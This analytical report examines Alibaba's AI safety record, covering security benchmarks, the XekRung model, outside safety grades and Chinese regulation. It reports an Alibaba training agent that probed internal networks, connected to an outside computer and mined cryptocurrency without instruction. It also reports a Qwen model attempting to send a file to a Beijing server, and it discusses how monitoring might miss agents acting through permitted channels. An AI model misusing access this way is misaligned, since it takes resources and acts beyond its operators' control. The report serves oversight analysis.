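Layers of protection help most when they fail for different reasons. If a model does something dangerous once in 100 attempts and a filter stops nine in ten dangerous actions, only one attempt in 1,000 gets through, provided the filter is no worse in cases where the model fails. If Alibaba guards Qwen with YuFeng-XGuard, which is a further-trained version of Qwen, the two may well fail in some of the same cases. Limits on what an agent can open or spend avoid this problem because they don't depend on a model's judgment.

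### SecCodeBench

Zhang thought the risk was most concentrated where agents call tools and run code, and that both depend on how well the underlying model writes code. Alibaba therefore worked to train Qwen on real software flaws. As evidence that this worked, it claimed first place among open models on SecCodeBench, a test of whether AI models write secure code.

*SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version of the benchmark. Its 27 authors have a conflict of interest, since they come from Alibaba Group and Tsinghua and include Junyang Lin, a co-author of the Qwen3 technical report. The 98 test cases come from flaws that Alibaba's security experts found in the company's own code. They cover 22 types of flaw in five programming languages, and more than half are in Java.

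In each case, the model must write or repair one missing or flawed function in a working project. For example, one function measures how quickly another computer replies. The flawed version inserts the computer's address into a system command, so an attacker can hide a second command in the address. The test first checks that the new function works, and gives the model up to three more tries if it doesn't. It then supplies addresses that contain hidden commands and checks whether any of those commands run. A panel of AI models votes on flaws that such tests can't settle, such as weak encryption.

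Each case runs ten times, and the score is the share of successes, weighted by severity. A critical flaw counts twice as much as a high-severity one and four times as much as a medium one, so the 34 critical cases make up about 55% of the score. Tasks whose prompts warn the model about security count a quarter as much as those without a warning, which is sensible because most programmers don't add one.

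The design is careful, but Alibaba's claim to lead is hard to assess because Huanqiu reported no score and named no rivals. Chen and colleagues chose unpublished flaws so that models could not have seen the answers in training. That protection is weaker for Qwen, because Alibaba drew on its own security experience to train it. Zhang also said that Qwen's code security had reached the industry's highest level, which is a broader claim than first place among open models.

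A system may also rank high and still perform poorly. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (October 2026) tested six leading coding agents on 450 tasks, and the best agent produced code that both worked and was secure on only 25% of them. The Qwen team supplied computing power and models for the test.

### XekRung and CyberGym

Alibaba's most striking result is XekRung, a model trained for security work. The Alibaba Security AGI Lab's *XekRung Technical Report* (2026) describes an early version from April with 8 billion parameters, built on Qwen3-8B. Some of the training data came directly from the security team's daily work, including detection rules, alerts, incident response playbooks and system logs. The model averaged 81.04% on 15 security benchmarks, up from 72.01% for Qwen3-8B, and scored less than a point lower on general benchmarks.

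In September 2026 a larger version, XekRung-27B, ranked first on the model leaderboard of CyberGym, a benchmark run by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Sina reported that it scored 88.9%, ahead of models from Google (86.3%), OpenAI (85.6%), Zhipu (84.5%) and DeepSeek (83.3%). Alibaba's AAIG account said that XekRung had between 1/27 and 1/370 as many parameters as comparable models. Part of that range must be an estimate, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the size of their models. Still, with 27 billion parameters, XekRung-27B is small for a leading model, which makes it cheap to run.

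CyberGym contains 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. For each flaw, the AI gets the project's code and a description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. According to *CyberGym* (2025), the median description is 24 words long, and the median project has 387,491 lines of code. XekRung's 2.6-point lead over Google means it triggered about 39 more flaws.

The ranking dates from September 28, so the model may no longer lead. A second CyberGym leaderboard ranks complete agent systems, which can add their own tools and procedures, and some of these had already scored higher. In August, CGAIG's *Fudan Team Ranks Second Globally in Latest International AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2026) put a Fudan University agent at 91.2%, and Gibson (2026), in *TrendAI ranks first on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark*, reported 97% for a system from the security company TrendAI.

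The system built around a model can affect its score more than differences between models do. Tencent (2026) scored 84.0% with a Zhipu model that had scored 68.7% in a general-purpose coding agent. The model leaderboard gives every model the same basic setup, so XekRung's first place there reflects a fair comparison. But the security company depthfirst warns in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that even the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than real skill. The company would rather test whether an AI can find unknown flaws, fix them and avoid false alarms.

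CyberGym measures skill at security work, which attackers can use as well as defenders. A model that can turn a 24-word description of a flaw into a working trigger helps a company reproduce and repair the flaw, but it would also help a criminal who reads the same description in a public warning and looks for machines that haven't been updated. The benchmark doesn't test whether XekRung would refuse to help that criminal, or whether it stays within its instructions when it works alone.

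## Where outside assessments question that case

Alibaba could do everything described so far and still tell the public very little about whether Qwen is safe. AAIG's papers cover research models and filters, and XekRung's scores measure skill at finding software flaws. Customers can't learn from either what Qwen will do when someone asks for help with a weapon, or when it runs unattended with access to a company's files. The word 安全 makes this gap harder to see, because Alibaba can use it for content screening, legal compliance and cybersecurity, all of which it would need even if its AI models never did anything unexpected.

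Two outside groups have raised the problem of disclosure. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, counted safety results for Chinese models in October 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published grades for nine companies in July. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) also partly supports the complaint about compliance, since the reviewers urged Alibaba to "move beyond passive deference to regulation".

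Neither group graded Alibaba Security. SemiAnalysis counted models, while the institute graded "Alibaba Cloud", a label that was already slightly out of date because Tongyi Lab had left the cloud business in March. The institute's index has one line, under Alibaba's strengths, about a "two-layered safety strategy" in which the security department is one layer and the team that works on Qwen itself is the other.

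### What Alibaba discloses

SemiAnalysis found a safety result at launch for only 9 of 857 Chinese models, or about 1%. The count doesn't show how many of the nine were Alibaba's, gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship, and leaves out results published later. But many customers choose a model around its launch, so a result published months later is less useful to them.

Seven outside experts graded the companies in the index on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Alibaba Cloud got a D-, with a score of 0.87 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. That put it sixth, just behind Zhipu (listed as Z.ai), which scored 0.88. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66).

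| Domain | What the reviewers looked at | Alibaba Cloud | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing, rewards for finding unsafe behavior | F | C+ |
| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | C- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | Published risk limits and what happens when a model reaches them | D- | B- |
| Existential safety | Plans and research for controlling very capable AI | F | D+ |
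| Governance and accountability | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers | D- | B |
| Information sharing | Model instructions, incident reports, policy positions | D | B+ |

Alibaba Cloud received the same letter grade and a score of 0.98 in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The drop in score means little because the institute added two indicators and a new reviewer between editions.

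The F for risk assessment is the most damaging grade for Alibaba's case. The Future of Life Institute found no published tests of whether Qwen 3.5 Max could help with biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, do AI research by itself, scheme against its operators or manipulate people. It also found no public mention of outside testers before release and no program that rewards people for getting the model to misbehave. The security response center's bounties are for software flaws.

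An F doesn't prove that Alibaba ran no such tests. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explains that the grades rest largely on public documents. The institute admits that it has trouble telling poor disclosure from poor practice. It sent each company a survey to fill the gaps, but Alibaba didn't answer. Zhipu's answers described a safety team of more than ten technical staff and the logging of all internal use of its models. Reviewers gave Zhipu credit for both, so Alibaba might have improved its grade by answering.

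Some of the criteria also suit Western companies better. The ten indicators for information sharing include taking part in G7 and EU schemes, answering the institute's own survey, and endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence for now. A company could do poorly on all of these and still test its models well. The missing test results for Qwen matter more, because they would be useful to customers in any country.

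Alibaba didn't answer the survey, but it can point to four years of governance reports, AAIG's papers, and the open weights of many Qwen models, which let outsiders run their own tests. The Future of Life Institute treats open weights as a form of deep access for researchers. It also counted four Alibaba papers since 2024 on preventing extreme risks, compared with none from Zhipu or DeepSeek and 46 from Anthropic since 2023. One reviewer called Qwen's results on safety benchmarks "stronger than expected".

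That is a decent answer to the claim that Alibaba does no safety research, but a weaker one to the complaint about launches, because outsiders can test open weights only once they are available to everyone, including people who want to misuse them.

### Which risks the rules and tests cover

Alibaba's strongest reply is its compliance with Chinese AI rules, because breaking them carries penalties. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the rules require AI providers to file their algorithms with the authorities and assess a service's security before they launch it. Providers must also label AI-generated content, record where training data came from, and make models refuse certain requests. Regulators can suspend a service or fine a provider up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover.

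A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out how to do the security assessment. It is formally voluntary, but regulators use it to judge whether a company has obeyed the binding rules. Alibaba cites Qwen's certification under a national standard for generative AI, presumably this one, as evidence of "AI safety". The certification is some evidence, since it relates to duties that Alibaba can't simply drop. By contrast, the institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

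The limits of the certificate lie in what the rules cover. According to the institute, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the special risks of the most capable models. A draft standard from Shanghai lists help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication as dangerous abilities, but its specific testing requirement concerns cyberattacks. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 calls for regular tests of whether a model might escape human control, but it is policy guidance and carries no legal penalty. (The institute's account isn't entirely consistent. It says that even voluntary standards don't address these risks, then describes one on risk management that lists some of them in an appendix.)

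Alibaba has also made voluntary promises. In 2024 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, published a set of AI safety commitments, which Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu signed. The signatories promised to:

- appoint a leader for AI security and safety, and set up teams to assess risks
- test models for reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance and law
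- protect training data from tampering, and run simulated attacks on their infrastructure
- tell the public about their safety measures and their models' limitations
- assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields"

The last promise comes closest to the dangers in the index, but it is vague and concerns abuse by people. None of the clauses the Future of Life Institute quotes deals with an AI system acting against its operators. One reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic".

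The promise about public information is more awkward for Alibaba, because a customer who asks for Qwen's safety results can point to Alibaba's own promise to be open about safety rather than rely on an American nonprofit's criteria. A smaller open question is whether the leader Alibaba promised to appoint is Xue Hui of AAIG, Zhang Rong of Tongyi Lab or someone else.

CAICT also tests models. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that the academy invited companies to register models for testing in June and July and would then issue certificates and publicize the results. This could bring more disclosure from a body that Alibaba doesn't control, but only about models that companies choose to enter.

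The table compares the rules and commitments with the evaluations that Alibaba has published.

| Risk | Binding Chinese rules | Voluntary commitments | Alibaba's published evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal or harmful answers | Refusals, labels, assessment before launch | Covered only in general terms | Oyster-I, YuFeng-XGuard |
| Insecure code and software flaws | General cybersecurity law | Simulated attacks on infrastructure | SecCodeBench, XekRung on CyberGym |
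| Help with biological or chemical weapons | No specific test | Abuse "in frontier fields" | None found by the institute for Qwen 3.5 Max |
| Deception or loss of control | No specific test | No clause among those quoted | None found by the institute for Qwen 3.5 Max |

Alibaba could defend these priorities. In November 2026, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* judged that the most pressing risks were crime and misuse, false information, and failures of critical systems, and said that researchers still don't understand well what might trigger a catastrophe. Alibaba's work on fraud, harmful content and insecure code therefore addresses much of what already hurts people.

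But the same report recommends testing for dangerous abilities before deployment wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, with limits set in advance. Alibaba Cloud was among the contributors, although the report doesn't represent the views of any one institution. A lack of expertise is also an unlikely explanation for the gap, at least for cyberattacks. A company that can train a leading model for triggering software flaws should be able to measure how well Qwen triggers them and publish the results.

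### Whether security staff can change a release

The public evidence reviewed here includes no example of Alibaba Security or AAIG delaying a Qwen model or changing one before release. Such an example would make Alibaba's case much stronger. Companies often settle these matters in private, so the lack of a public example doesn't mean it never happened.

The Future of Life Institute looked for people with the power to stop a release. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders can reject them, and a board committee can reverse the leaders' decision. At Anthropic, a designated officer and the chief executive must both approve. For Alibaba, the institute could only quote the Chinese commitments. It marked the entries for internal advice, audit and oversight "not applicable" because Alibaba had not published a framework to examine.

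Alibaba would presumably respond by pointing to its Risk Management Committee, where the head of group security can raise objections. But the committee's annual reviews are a slow way to check AI models, and Alibaba hasn't said that the committee considers individual releases.

Employees might also object to a release. The institute found no public whistleblower policy at Alibaba, but the company's code of ethics protects people who report violations of the law, the code or company policy. Without published safety limits for Qwen, an employee may struggle to show that a risky release violates any of these. Reviewers also marked Alibaba down for what they called retaliation against an employee who reported a sexual assault. That case did not involve AI, but it could discourage employees from speaking up.

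Another small clue is that the Qwen team has its own guard models. It may well work with AAIG, but it evidently doesn't depend on AAIG for this kind of protection.

#### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

The best evidence that security work helps with AI risks comes from an accident. According to the Future of Life Institute, an Alibaba agent in training began to probe internal networks, opened a connection to an outside computer and used some of the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, all without being told to. Alibaba's firewall issued alerts, which turned out to coincide with particular training sessions. The researchers then described the episode in a paper.

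This directly supports Alibaba's argument, because ordinary network monitoring, designed to catch human intruders, detected an AI system misusing its access before the AI researchers noticed. Alibaba also deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing result. But the firewall reacted to behavior already under way, and an agent that did its damage through permitted channels might not have triggered it. The account doesn't identify which security team ran the firewall, and because the incident took place in training, it offers little evidence of who approves a release.

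Reviewers credited Alibaba with having "properly addressed" the incident, but they may have been working from a faulty sheet. Below the description of the incident, the index lists emergency measures, including a practice drill and the ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, and attributes them to a company's survey answers. Alibaba did not answer the survey, so the list must describe another company's measures, most likely Zhipu's.

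#### The file and the Beijing server

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, reported in 2026 that a Qwen model had tried to send a test file to a server in Beijing. Cohere sells competing models and stands to gain if businesses distrust Qwen, so the result would be more convincing if an independent group repeated it. The attempt could also have an innocent cause, such as training on Chinese code that routinely uses Chinese servers. Either way, a business with confidential files would want to prevent such transfers, for instance by blocking the model's access to unknown addresses.

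Suspicion of Alibaba in Washington makes such a report more contentious. The institute notes that in November 2025 the *Financial Times* described a White House memo accusing Alibaba of helping Chinese military operations against American targets. The newspaper couldn't verify the accusation, and Alibaba called it "completely false". Cohere's test doesn't settle that dispute, because a destination address alone doesn't show why a model used it.

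#### The filtered model

Alibaba says it filtered the training data for a model released in November 2026 to remove offensive cyber skills. Of the three cases, this one is the most relevant to releases, because Alibaba says it changed the training data for safety reasons. The security department was plausibly involved, since its experience would help distinguish material that teaches attack from material that teaches defence. But that isn't evidence that the department asked for the filter or could have insisted on it.

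Filtering has an advantage over guard models and firewalls when a company releases open weights. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without Alibaba's other protections, but doing so doesn't give the model knowledge it never acquired. Further training might, however. Alibaba's engineers made the early version of XekRung by training an ordinary Qwen model further in security work. An attacker with enough data could attempt the same with the filtered model, although they would have to teach it more.
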